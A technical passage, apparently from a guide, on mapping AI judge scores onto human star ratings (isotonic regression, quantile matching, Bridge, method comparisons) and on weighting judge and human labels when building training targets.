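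Landesberg and Narayan recommend a warning when more than 5% of the scores lie outside the anchors' range and the map is flat at its ends. They would then report how systems rank but not their average quality. On a five-star scale, where no error can exceed four stars, errors in 5% of the items can shift the overall average by at most 0.2 stars. That limit is less reassuring for training, where each item has its own target. If 4% of the 100,000 judged items had a score of 10, the warning would not trigger, but 4,000 items would receive targets that no rating supports. Having people rate a few dozen of them would be a cheap remedy.

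### Choosing the anchors at random

A calibrated judge score is an average over a particular mix of responses, so the anchors should be a random sample of the responses the team wants to score. Suppose that good responses average 4.5 stars and poor ones 2.5, and that the judge gives an 8 to 60% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. If half of all responses are good, three quarters of the responses scored 8 are good, and responses with that score average 4.0 stars. If only a fifth of all responses are good, the average for a score of 8 falls to 3.36 stars. The judge's scoring rates are the same in both cases, but a map fitted on one mix would be wrong by more than half a star for a score of 8 on the other.

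Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on 9,999 comparisons in which response A won about half the time. When A won only 30% of the comparisons used for calibration, the calibrated estimates were 0.14 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. When A won 70% of them, the estimates were too high by the same amount. Teams run this risk when they reuse old anchors, such as ratings collected to study an earlier model's failures.

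A team may still have good reasons to sample unevenly, such as wanting more ratings of rare kinds of response. If it does, it should record each response's chance of selection and weight each anchor by the inverse of that chance. Suppose 90% of the responses with a judge score of 8 are of ordinary length and average 4.1 stars, while 10% are very long and average 3.1. The overall average is 4.0. If the team gives long responses nine times the usual chance of selection, half the anchors at this score will be long and their unweighted average will be 3.6. Weighting each ordinary anchor nine times as heavily as each long one brings the average back to 4.0. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of a kind of response that had no chance of selection.

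The problem is milder if selection depends only on the judge score. Oversampling items the judge scored 9 leaves the average human rating at each score correct and changes only the weight each score gets when blocks merge.

Whether a map is suitable depends on what it will be used for. In the hospital study, experts reviewed 300 cases. Of these, 139 were chosen at random, with some balancing between types of diagnosis, and 161 were chosen because AI models and ward doctors disagreed about them. A map fitted on these cases might be wrong for ordinary admissions. However, the judges later scored diagnoses of the same 300 cases, so the mix of cases matched. The mix of models differed somewhat, because the experts had scored output from 23 models and the comparison covered ten.

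Optimizing the choice of anchors seems to improve on random selection only when there are very few anchors. Züfle and colleagues searched 1,000 candidate sets for the one that best aligned judges' scores with human scores of recorded conversations. They then tested it on a judge left out of the search, measuring the distance between the judge's and humans' score distributions on other conversations. With eight anchors, the best-performing map was a straight line that gave the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. It left a distance of 0.64 with random sets and 0.49 with the optimized set. With 128 anchors, the same method left distances of 0.45 and 0.46. The search also relied on existing human scores, so it is useful for calibrating new judges on an old dataset but of little use to a team deciding which responses to have rated.

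### Fitting and applying on different folds

An isotonic map looks more accurate on the anchors it was fitted to than it really is. In the worked example, its mean squared error on those anchors is 0.08, far below the noise of 0.4 in the mean of two ratings, so the map must be fitting some of that noise.

A fairer test leaves out one anchor at a time, fits the map on the other seven and predicts the missing rating. At score 9, the fitted value of 4.5 is that anchor's own rating. Without that anchor, the map ends at score 8 and clipping gives 4.0. Repeating this for all eight anchors gives a mean squared error of 0.53, nearly seven times the original 0.08. Subtracting the 0.4 of rating noise leaves 0.13 as an estimate of the calibrated judge's own error, though an estimate from eight anchors means very little. Subtracting the same noise from 0.08 would give a negative error.

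With a larger anchor set the team can work in folds:

1. Divide the anchors into, say, five folds, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.
2. For each fold, fit the map on the other four and apply it to the one left out.
3. Use these held-out values to measure the judge's error, and as the calibrated judge scores of the anchors themselves.
4. Fit a final map on all the anchors and apply it to the items that only the judge has scored.

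Bassett and colleagues tested their maps on five folds and then refitted them on all 330 evaluations. Landesberg and Narayan also keep the held-out values for later calculations. Blending needs these values because the team will average each anchor's star rating with its calibrated judge score. If that score came from a map fitted on the same star rating, the rating would count twice, and the judge would appear to agree with people more than it does.

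### Small blocks and the ends of the scale

The algorithm can produce a block that contains only one anchor. In the running example, the standard error from rating noise is about 0.18 stars for a block of 25 anchors with one rating each, and 0.89 for a block of one. The team can set a minimum block size and merge any smaller block with a neighbor. A minimum of two would turn the worked fit into 2.0 for scores 2 to 4, 3.0 for scores 5 to 7 and 4.25 for scores 8 and 9. Merging neighbors keeps the values in order and the mean at 2.94. But scores 8 and 9 now map to the same star value, so the minimum should be no larger than needed to limit the noise.

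The ends of the map need extra care because the errors there are lopsided. Suppose people would give 4.0 stars on average at judge scores of both 8 and 9, and the observed rating at 8 is exactly 4.0. If the observed rating at 9 is half a star too high by chance, the map keeps it at 4.5. If it is half a star too low, the algorithm averages it with the rating at 8, giving 3.75 for both scores. These errors of +0.5 and −0.25 don't cancel, so the map tends to be too high at the top of the scale and, by the same reasoning, too low at the bottom.

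If judges give few responses their highest scores, a random sample has the fewest anchors where this error is greatest. Training then moves the policy towards responses with those scores. Setting a minimum block size helps, as does sampling more anchors at both ends of the score range, with the weights described above.

Refitting takes little compute, because the algorithm's running time grows only linearly with the number of anchors once they are sorted. The team can therefore refit the map on many random resamples of the data to see how uncertain each part of it is. Landesberg and Narayan did this 2,000 times, drawing whole prompts at a time. If the value at score 9 ranges from 3.9 to 4.8 across refits, the team should collect more ratings there before relying on the difference between an 8 and a 9.

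### What a map from the score alone cannot repair

The map uses only the judge score, so it gives the same number of stars to any two responses with the same score. Among responses with a judge score of 8, the ordinary ones average 4.1 stars and the very long ones 3.1, but the map assigns 4.0 to all of them. That is right on average for this score, but 0.9 stars too high on average for the very long responses. Training a model on these targets would therefore still reward length. More anchors would make the 4.0 estimate more precise but would not reduce the 0.9-star error.

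The same goes for any other feature that affects the judge's scores more than people's ratings, such as a confident tone. The problem won't show up in the overall held-out error, but it can show up when the team breaks the errors down by that feature. For length, a simple check is to average the errors separately for short and long responses.

### Adding length in a two-stage map

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a version with two stages when the team can measure a feature that biases the judge. With response length as the feature, it works as follows:

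1. Fit a smooth function g(judge score, length) that predicts the star rating on the anchors. They use splines, which are flexible curves made of joined pieces, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small.
2. Convert each value of g to its rank among the anchors, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1.
3. Fit an isotonic regression from this rank to the star rating.

Isotonic regression uses only the order of its inputs, so converting scores to ranks does not change the fitted values at the anchors, only how the map interpolates between them. The final isotonic step preserves the mean on the anchors for any function g, so the team can replace the splines with, say, a random forest. Fitting g needs the same fold-splitting as fitting the map, since a flexible model can overfit the anchors more than isotonic regression does.

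Suppose the fitted function is g = 1 + 0.4 × score − 0.1 × length, with length in hundreds of words. A response with a judge score of 8 and 900 words has an index of 3.3. One with a score of 7 and 200 words has an index of 3.6, so the isotonic step will give it at least as many stars as the longer response, even though the judge preferred the longer one. The monotonicity assumption now applies to the index, so calibration can reverse the judge's ranking, which makes the correction possible. The two-stage version can even follow a real drop in quality among the judge's 10s, because g can fall as the score rises.

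The function g is fitted to predict human ratings, so it removes only the part of the judge's preference for length that exceeds people's. If people prefer somewhat longer answers, the index keeps that preference.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which used GPT-5 in place of human raters, adding response length raised the share of system pairs ranked correctly from 91.8% to 94.4%. But the error in the systems' estimated average quality rose slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team with few anchors has particular reason to test the map with and without length on held-out folds, because if one response in ten is very long, 200 random anchors include only about 20 long ones for estimating how much the judge overrates them.

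## Choosing a calibration map and the number of human labels

Isotonic regression is one of several ways to convert judge scores to stars. Some alternatives assume more about the shape of the curve, some use information beyond the judge's score, and quantile matching has a different aim. The right choice depends mainly on how many anchors a team has and what it will do with the converted scores.

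### Straight lines and S-curves

The simplest map is a straight line fitted to the anchors by least squares, g(j) = α + βj, where j is the judge score. For the eight anchors in the running example, the line is g(j) = 1.01 + 0.35j. It also gives 1.01 stars for a judge score of 0 and 4.52 for a 10, where isotonic regression had no anchors.

Fitting a line assumes that one more judge point is worth the same number of stars everywhere on the scale, but it needs few labels because every anchor helps to estimate the same slope and intercept. In the previous section's leave-one-out test, the line has a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.53 for isotonic regression. Eight anchors are too few to show which map is better, but simple maps are often more accurate on small samples.

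The line's advantage shrinks slowly as anchors are added. Suppose the team had 200 anchors with one rating each, spread evenly over the judge scores from 0 to 10, and that ratings at any one score had a variance of 1.4 (0.8 from rating noise and 0.6 from real differences between responses). Each score would have about 18 anchors, whose average rating would have a standard error of 0.28 stars. The line's standard error would be 0.08 stars in the middle and 0.16 at either end. The standard error of isotonic regression usually falls in between, because it merges scores that are out of order. The line is therefore hard to beat unless the true curve bends away from it by a couple of tenths of a star.

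Platt scaling, a method for turning a classifier's scores into probabilities, replaces the line with an S-curve that cannot leave the scale. For five stars it is

g(j) = 1 + 4σ(Aj + B)

where σ is the logistic function and A and B are fitted by minimizing cross-entropy. With A = 0.4 and B = −2, moving from a judge score of 4 to 6 adds 0.79 stars, while moving from 8 to 10 adds 0.45. The S-curve needs about as few labels as the line, and it fits badly if the real relationship has another shape.

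With very few anchors, it helps to pull the slope towards a default. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fits a Bayesian line that starts from the assumption that judge scores need no change. In the running example, that means a slope of 0.4, because ten judge points cover four stars. Where a judge scores several criteria, the model also pulls each criterion's line towards the average line, so a new criterion with only five anchors still gets a usable map. The slope also helps check the judge. If it is probably below 0.3 when both scales run from 1 to 5 (0.12 in the running example), Morandi advises examining the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores.

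Morandi compared this line with a flexible curve, a neural network trained to minimize squared error, on 1,700 responses from the public dataset UltraFeedback. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not from people, and the judge was simulated, with a built-in bend that no line can fit. With 100 anchors, the two maps were about equally accurate on single items. With 1,500, the mean absolute error was 0.320 points for the curve and 0.359 for the line. Morandi estimates that a line improves little beyond 30 to 50 anchors, but the 1,400 extra labels gave the curve an advantage of only 0.04 points, even though the test was designed to contain a bend.

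### Quantile matching

Quantile matching gives a response the star rating that holds the same place among human ratings as its judge score holds among judge scores:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of responses with a judge score of j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ turns that share into a star rating. If 90% of judge scores are 8 or lower and 90% of human ratings are 4.5 or lower, a judge score of 8 becomes 4.5 stars. For the eight anchors, this means sorting the scores and the ratings separately and pairing them in order.

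| Judge score | Star rating | Isotonic | Line | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.06 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.41 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.76 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.11 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.46 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.82 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.17 | 4.5 |

The matched scores have the same variance as the ratings, 0.90, while the isotonic values have 0.82 and the line's values 0.65.

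Quantile matching doesn't use information about which rating belongs to which response, so the team can match the two distributions without having any items in both sets, as long as the human-rated and judge-scored items are random samples of the same kind of response. But the method assumes that the judge ranks responses as people do. If a judge ranked them in reverse order, the worst responses would get 5 stars, even though the matched scores would still have the right distribution.

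A simpler version matches only the mean and standard deviation. Züfle and colleagues recommend it for new judges and supply a fixed set of 32 conversations for fitting it. The map is a line with slope SD_H/SD_J, the standard deviation of the human ratings divided by that of the judge scores. The least-squares line has the same slope multiplied by r, the correlation between judge scores and ratings. In the running example, r is 0.85, the matched line's slope is 0.41, and the least-squares line's slope is 0.35. With a weaker judge, r would be lower, which would flatten the least-squares line but not the matched line.

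### A judge that is pure noise

Suppose people use all five star levels equally often, and a broken judge gives every response a random number between 0 and 10. The average star rating is then 3.0 at every judge score. Given enough anchors, isotonic regression and the least-squares line would both assign about 3.0 to every response, which is the best anyone can do with this judge. Quantile matching would give 5 stars to every response with a judge score above 8 and 1 star to every response with a score below 2. The distribution of stars would match that of the human ratings, but the mean squared error would be 4, compared with 2 for assigning 3.0 throughout.

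Real judges are better than this. If judge scores and human ratings are linearly related with correlation r, and the ratings have variance σ², the expected squared error is σ²(1 − r²) for regression and 2σ²(1 − r) for matching the mean and standard deviation. At r = 0.9 these are 0.19σ² and 0.20σ², so the choice hardly matters. At r = 0.5 they are 0.75σ² and σ², so matched scores are no more accurate than giving every response the average rating.

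A training target should match the average rating people would give the responses that receive it, and regression estimates that average. Suppose quantile matching gives 5.0 stars to a response that only the judge has scored, but people would rate such responses 4.2 on average. In the training data, that response would outrank one that ten people had rated 4.6 on average. Matching also exaggerates the gaps between judge-scored responses, so soft preference labels computed from those gaps would be too confident. If each anchor has only one rating, the spread of human ratings that matching copies also includes rating noise.

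Quantile matching makes more sense when a team wants to know the spread of ratings, for instance what share of responses people would give one star. Calibrated averages would understate that share. Morandi therefore tests a map separately on the overall mean, on single items and on the shape of the distribution. A map that assigns the overall mean to every response passes the first test perfectly but does badly on the other two.

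### Using more than the score

A judge often writes a rationale before giving its score, and the rationale may contain information that the score leaves out. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, turn the rationale e into a vector φ(e) of 4,096 numbers and fit a regression on that vector and the score together:

g(e, j) = θ · [φ(e), j] + c

A penalty keeps the coefficients θ small, which is essential because there are so many. On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, the calibration map reduced the mean squared error of one judge, Prometheus, from 6.35 to 2.63. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, the error fell from 2.23 to 1.43. The maps were fitted to 859 and 2,030 human ratings, respectively, but maps fitted to only 86 and 203 ratings still had lower error than the raw judge scores.

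However, most of that improvement doesn't depend on the rationale. Predicting the average human score for every response, without a judge, would have reduced the errors to about 2.87 on the summaries and 1.56 on HelpSteer2, which are the variances implied by the paper's counts of human scores. Rank correlation, which a constant prediction can't improve, rose from 0.15 to 0.24 on HelpSteer2 but fell from 0.32 to 0.29 on the summaries. The journal version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration* (2026), claims consistent improvement over the original judges only on the metrics that the maps optimize.

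The HelpSteer2 predictions also show that a regression map stays close to the average score when the judge is weak. People gave the top score to 432 of 1,038 responses, and the map predicted it for 11. These predictions would be useless for estimating how many responses deserve the top score, but they are reasonable training targets because the judge's scores gave little evidence about which responses those were.

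*LLM-Rubric* (2025) gets extra information by asking the judge several rubric questions. For each question, the judge gives a probability for every possible answer, and a calibration network uses these probabilities to predict the human judgment. The network has far more parameters than a linear map, so a small anchor set of human-rated examples is unlikely to be enough to fit it.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, take a more structured approach called Bridge. They assume that each response has a hidden human preference score Z_H, and that the judge works from a distorted version of it:

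Z_J = βZ_H + γ · X

X contains features such as length, and γ measures how much each feature shifts the judge relative to people. A set of thresholds α_k converts the hidden score to ratings through P(rating below k) = σ(α_k − Z_H). The fitting has three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible rating, either from the model's output probabilities or by sampling its answer 50 times.
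2. Find the Z_J for each response that best reproduces those probabilities.
3. Fit the thresholds, β and γ to the human ratings.

The result is a probability for each star level. The average of the star levels, weighted by these probabilities, can serve as a calibrated judge score. Adding up each level's probabilities over many responses estimates how many would get one star or five, without assigning an extreme rating to any response whose quality is uncertain.

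Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge on six judges with 20 to 320 human labels. It improved on the raw judges' accuracy and calibration in both datasets, and most of the gain came without any features in X. With features included, and after the model accounted for human preferences, all six judges unexpectedly gave longer responses lower scores than people would. The judge in the running example gives longer responses higher scores than people would, as do the judges in much of the literature. A team should therefore estimate the direction of a length bias from its own anchors before correcting it. Maia Polo and colleagues consider Bridge's assumptions its main weakness, since the estimates can be misleading if the equations have the wrong form or X omits something important.

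### A comparison of 17 methods

Subasic and colleagues ran a broader comparison of these maps. Four main judges (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) produced 62,621 judgments on five datasets: BiGGen Bench, FLASK, HelpSteer2, SummEval and UPHELD. The researchers tested every method on the same held-out 30% of the data and repeated each run three times. As the previous section reported, calibration left the median rank correlation unchanged at 0.494, so the methods differed in how well they corrected the scale.

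The table gives medians for some of the methods. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of stars scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The raw judge's figures are calculated from the percentage improvements in the paper.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% | – |
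| Quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% | 1 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% | 2 |
| Two-stage isotonic (*Causal Judge Evaluation*) | 0.55 | 0.34 | 54% | 7 |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% | 9 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% | 12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.62 | 0.41 | 55% | 16 |

Quantile matching ranked first and isotonic regression twelfth. Isotonic regression reduced the mean absolute error by 26% and tied for the highest number of exact matches, but it left the score distribution 8.6% further from the human one than the raw scores were. The paper's results cover 17 methods and rank Dawid–Skene second, but its conclusion refers to 15 methods and ranks Dawid–Skene sixth.

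This ranking is weak evidence about training targets. One of its three measures is the Wasserstein distance, which quantile matching directly minimizes. A regression map does worse on it because its outputs are supposed to have less spread than human ratings. On the other two measures, mean absolute error and exact matches, a guess that differs from the average can also score better. Suppose that at some judge score 60% of responses get 5 stars and 40% get 2, for an average of 3.8. Always guessing 5 gives a mean absolute error of 1.2 and matches exactly 60% of the time, while guessing 3.8 gives an error of 1.44 and never matches. But guessing 3.8 has the lower mean squared error, 2.16 compared with 3.6. Isotonic regression minimizes squared error, which Subasic and colleagues did not report. A team could compute it on its own held-out anchors in a few minutes.

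The dataset mattered more than the method. Most methods got within 5% of the study's reference error (the average for methods fitted on all the available anchors) on the other datasets, but none did on BiGGen Bench. BiGGen Bench covers nine capabilities, such as planning and tool use, and has a separate scoring rubric for each item, so an 8 for one item may not mean the same as an 8 for another. A single curve has to average over these different relationships between judge scores and human ratings, and more anchors won't separate them. Calibration can still help on such data, since Bridge improved on raw judges on the same benchmark.

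Calibration also made some cheaper judges more competitive. It closed about 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving a difference of 0.023 stars. It closed much less of the gap for most of the smaller judges, and for one with 2 billion parameters the gap widened. A team choosing between a more expensive judge and more human ratings may do better to buy the ratings, provided the cheaper judge already ranks responses reasonably well.

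### How many labels to collect

Subasic and colleagues also tested when to stop collecting anchors, comparing fixed stops at 100 and 200 anchors with five adaptive rules that stop once the error seems to have settled. Both fixed stops did better than every adaptive rule. Stopping at 200 left the error 5% to 6% above the lowest level reached at any point in the run, and about equal to the error after using all the data. Stopping at 100 left it about 9% above the lowest level and 2% above the final one. The adaptive rules sometimes stopped far too early, and in the worst cases the error was more than twelve times as high as it could have been.

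That test covered methods that update as labels arrive, so it excluded isotonic regression, which the researchers fitted only once, on a complete set of anchors. For methods fitted this way, using the whole pool of anchors instead of a tenth reduced the error by only 4.3% on average. Judging by the sizes of the datasets, a tenth of the pool was roughly 60 to 170 ratings per map. So for a map that uses only the judge score, most of the benefit seems to come from the first one or two hundred ratings.

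A team that fits several maps, such as one for coding answers and another for medical advice, needs 100 to 200 anchors for each, unless it lets the maps share information as Morandi's model does. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) argues that adding a judge can bring new information, but that the team needs enough human labels both to fit the larger model and to check that it is better. With a hundred labels, a second judge may add more error to the fit than it removes.

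### Isotonic regression in other studies

Isotonic regression did well in a study of emotion labels, although these differ considerably from star ratings. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, asked four language models which of 28 labels applied to each of 2,000 Reddit comments. They sampled 40 answers per comment and compared how often the model and human annotators chose each label. On held-out comments, isotonic maps reduced the distance between the two distributions by 12.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, 11.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, more than either rival method. For Qwen3-8B, which had the smallest distance to begin with, they increased it from 0.453 to 0.471. Subtracting each label's average error, a much simpler correction, reduced the distance by 9.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 11.3% for Llama, so much of the error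 that isotonic regression corrected in those two models was a constant offset for each label.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had mixed results when they added isotonic maps to Jury-on-Demand, a system that picks the most reliable of ten judges for each item. They fitted a separate map for each judge and dataset, then rebuilt the jury from the calibrated scores. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation with human scores, rose from 0.67 to 0.69 when judging whether answers were grounded in their sources, but fell from 0.49 to 0.46 when judging the completeness of summaries.

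Some of the maps gave every response the same score. That is correct for a judge whose scores carry no information, and one of the affected judges did have a correlation of −0.02 before calibration, but another had a correlation of 0.32. The likely cause is rounding, since the paper describes one judge's 5s turning into 4s, and that judge's correlation dropped from 0.62 to 0.54. Rounding calibrated values of 3.6 and 4.4 to 4 erases the difference between them. A training target doesn't have to be a whole number, so a team should keep the decimals.

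Regression can shrink differences between models' averages too much. In the hospital study by Bassett and colleagues, isotonic maps narrowed the gap between the best and worst sources of diagnoses from 29% to 13%. The ceiling at 5 accounts for some of the narrowing, but regression can also have this effect. Suppose single judge scores are so noisy that a one-point difference between two diagnoses predicts a difference of only 0.6 in the experts' scores. The noise cancels over hundreds of cases, so if two models truly differ by 0.5 points on average, the judge's averages will also differ by about 0.5, but the map reduces this to 0.3. The calibrated score is right for a diagnosis drawn at random from the whole pool, but it underrates the better model and overrates the worse one. A team that wants to compare models should check each model's average against some human ratings of that model's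 output.

### Which map to use

A reasonable way to choose a calibration map for training targets is to start with the number of anchors available to fit it. The limits below are rough and assume ratings about as noisy as those in the running example.

| Anchors per map | Suggested map |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 | A line with its slope pulled towards a default, or towards the slopes for similar tasks |
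| 30 to 100 | A line, an S-curve or Bridge without extra features |
| 100 to 300 | Isotonic regression, if it does at least as well as a line on held-out folds |
| More than 300 | The same, with length or other features added if they reduce the held-out error |

Regression on the full rationale probably needs at least as many labels as the upper end of that last range. The team should compare it with a map from the score alone as well as with the raw judge.

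If the prompts cover very different tasks or rubrics, it is usually better to split the anchors by task before choosing a more flexible curve. With 200 anchors over four tasks, fitting a separate line for each task will probably work better than fitting one isotonic map to all of them, provided the tasks differ. Plotting the raw average human rating at each judge score, separately for each task, will often show whether they do.

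The intended use can override all of this. A team that only needs to rank responses scored by the same judge can leave the scores as they are, because an increasing map would not change the order. Quantile matching or Bridge's probabilities are more suitable than calibrated averages for a report on how many responses people would give one star. The team in the running example will average its calibrated judge scores with human ratings and train on the result, so it needs a regression map. It keeps isotonic regression unless a straight line does better on the held-out folds.

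## Weighting each source by its reliability

Calibration puts the judge's scores on the star scale, but it doesn't make a calibrated 4.0 as reliable as a human 4. For a response with both labels, the team needs a blend weight, which sets each label's share of the blended target. It also needs loss weights, which set how much each example in the training set affects the model. The two kinds of weight must be chosen separately, because an error that matters little in one response can dominate training when 100,000 examples share it.

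### Blending two labels for one response

Suppose the map converts a response's judge score to 4.0 stars, and one person has rated the response 2. Before seeing any human rating, the team should expect the response's true value to be 4.0, though the true values of responses with this judge score vary around 4.0 with variance v_J. In Bayesian terms, this distribution is the prior, and the human rating is a measurement of the response's true value with error variance v_H.

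If the blend gives the human rating a weight of w and the judge a weight of 1 − w, and the two errors are independent, the blend has an error variance of

w² · v_H + (1 − w)² · v_J

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = v_J / (v_J + v_H)

This is inverse-variance weighting, so called because each source's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance.

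The team already knows that v_H is 0.8 for a single rating. To find v_J, it compares the held-out calibrated judge scores with single star ratings on the anchor set. The mean squared difference is 2.0, which includes the errors of both sources, so v_J is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. (The comparison of straight lines with isotonic maps assumed a more reliable judge, with v_J = 0.6.) The human weight is 1.2/2.0 = 0.6, and the blended target is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 2.8 stars. Its variance is 0.48, lower than that of either source.

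With k ratings instead of one, v_H falls to 0.8/k, so the human weight rises. In the table, the ratings again average 2 stars and the calibrated judge score is 4.0.

| Human ratings | Human weight | Blended target | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.36 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 2.24 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 2.13 | 0.08 |

In this example the judge's score is worth two-thirds of one human rating (0.8/1.2), however many ratings there are.

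The formula relies on a regression map. To blend quantile-matched scores correctly, the team would have to add the overall average rating as a third term.

The weight doesn't have to be exact. With 200 anchors, the measured 2.0 has a standard error of about 0.2 if the errors are roughly normal, which puts the human weight roughly between 0.56 and 0.64. Even a plain average of the two labels would only raise the error variance from 0.48 to 0.50.

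The same figures show which disagreements are worth checking. The difference between a single human rating and a calibrated judge score has a standard deviation of 1.41 stars, so a gap of two stars is ordinary. A human rating of 1 and a calibrated judge score of 4.8 differ by 2.7 standard deviations. The formula would combine them into 2.5 stars, but the gap may come from a rater's mistake or a response that the judge overrated, and another rating would help to show which.

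### Errors that both sources share

The rater and the judge may make the same mistake. Both may overrate confident answers, compared with the people whose taste is the target, or the rater may have seen the judge's score first. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the blend's variance gains a term 2w(1 − w)c, where c = ρ√(v_H · v_J), and the best human weight becomes

w = (v_J − c) / (v_J + v_H − 2c)

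For one rating and ρ = 0.3, c is 0.29 and w is 0.64. The more accurate source gains a little weight because the other adds less new information. This change hardly matters, but the blend's error variance is 0.62, not 0.48, so a team that ignored the correlation would be too confident in its targets. At correlations above 0.82, the formula gives the judge a negative weight. A weight of zero is safer, since the team will rarely know the correlation that precisely.

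Shared errors also distort the estimate of v_J. When the team subtracts one label from the other, the error they have in common cancels, and the judge looks more accurate than it is. If the measured difference is 2.0 and the true correlation is 0.3, v_J is about 1.95 instead of 1.2, and the right human weight is 0.79. The team can't detect this with the anchor set, because that set's star ratings contain the shared error. It needs better labels for some of the same responses, such as those in its trusted set.

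Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose a human rater and an AI judge each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, and both pick A. If their errors are independent, the probability that A is better is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are both right 72% of the time and both wrong 12% of the time, and the probability falls to 0.86. If they always err together, it is 0.80, the same as with either one alone.

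### Loss weights across the whole dataset

Blending changes the targets of only the few responses that have both labels. For the vast majority, the target is the calibrated judge score alone, and the team can choose only how much each response counts. It does this by setting the weights wᵢ in the training loss, Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ, which is summed over the examples.

Suppose a team has 1,000 human labels and 100,000 judge labels, and gives each human label a loss weight of 1 and each judge label 0.1. The human labels then have a total weight of 1,000 and the judge labels 10,000, so the judge labels still make up 91% of the weight.

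The judge also passes on 91% of its average bias to the trained model. With squared error, the best prediction for a group of similar responses is the weighted average of their targets. If the judge's targets are too high by b on average, and both sources cover the same mix of responses, the prediction is too high by 0.91b. The calibration map should have removed any overall bias, but very long responses with a judge score of 8 still get 0.9 stars too many. If very long responses are overrated by the same amount at other scores, the trained model's error on them depends on the loss weight as follows.

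| Loss weight of a judge label | Judge's share of total weight | Remaining error for very long responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.89 stars |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.82 stars |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.45 stars |
| 0.001 | 9% | 0.08 stars |

Inverse-variance weighting would work poorly here because it treats the judge's error variance of 1.2 as independent noise in each response. Over 100,000 responses, the random error averages out but the error that depends on length or tone remains. The formula would still give each judge label a weight of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67, and the judge would supply 98.5% of the total weight.

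Cutting the judge's weight to almost nothing has a cost too, since the model then learns from 1,000 noisy ratings. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) analyse this trade-off in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, where surrogate data means data from a cheaper source that may differ from the real one. In their simplest case, a model estimates d unknown averages from n real and m surrogate data points, with noise of variance 1. If the surrogate data have a share α of the total weight, the expected squared error is

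α²b² + d · (α²/m + (1 − α)²/n)

where b² is the squared bias of the surrogate source. The best share is

α = (d/n) / (b² + d/m + d/n)

This is the inverse-variance rule again, except that the surrogate source's squared bias now counts along with its noise.

In the running example, suppose the model has to learn the average quality of 250 kinds of response, each with four human ratings and 400 judge scores. If ratings within a kind have a variance of 2, the mean of four has an error variance of 0.5. If the judge is off by half a star in each kind, in either direction, its squared bias is 0.25. Ignoring the small noise in the mean of 400 judge scores, the judge's best share is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, which corresponds to a loss weight of 0.02. The expected squared error is then 0.17, compared with 0.21 at a weight of 0.1, 0.25 at a weight of 1, and 0.50 with human ratings alone. If the model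 had to learn only one average from all 1,000 human ratings, the judge's best share would be below 1%. The right loss weight therefore depends on how many human ratings there are for each average, as well as on how good the judge is.

In theory, the best share is never quite zero. Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated surrogate data can help slightly, because pulling several noisy averages a little towards almost any fixed point reduces their total error, a result known as Stein's paradox. The gain requires a well-chosen share. In their experiment with IMDB film reviews as real data and Rotten Tomatoes reviews as surrogate data, weighted training did better than training on either source alone, while unweighted training could get worse as they added surrogate reviews.

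*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that the best weight for synthetic data was about zero in the setting it analysed. This is compatible with the previous result, because the formula's best share approaches zero as the bias grows relative to the error in the real data. A team can't get its own value of b from either result, so later steps learn the weights from trusted labels and correct the loss for bias.

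Loss weights also lose their effect if a large network trains until it fits every target exactly. Weights determine which examples a network fits more closely when it can't fit them all, but this network can. It would reproduce a judge's wrong target for a response whether the weight was 1 or 0.01.

### Different weights for different tasks

An AI judge's reliability can vary widely between tasks. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored samples of participants' work on three tasks without seeing the AI judge's scores. The judge's correlation with their average was 0.575 for image generation, 0.171 for outreach and 0.156 for inventing acronyms. Squaring these correlations suggests that the judge's scores accounted for about a third of the variation in human scores on the first task and 2% to 3% on the other two. The judge also agreed better with people on Claude's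 outputs than on GPT's, so reliability can also depend on which model wrote the response.

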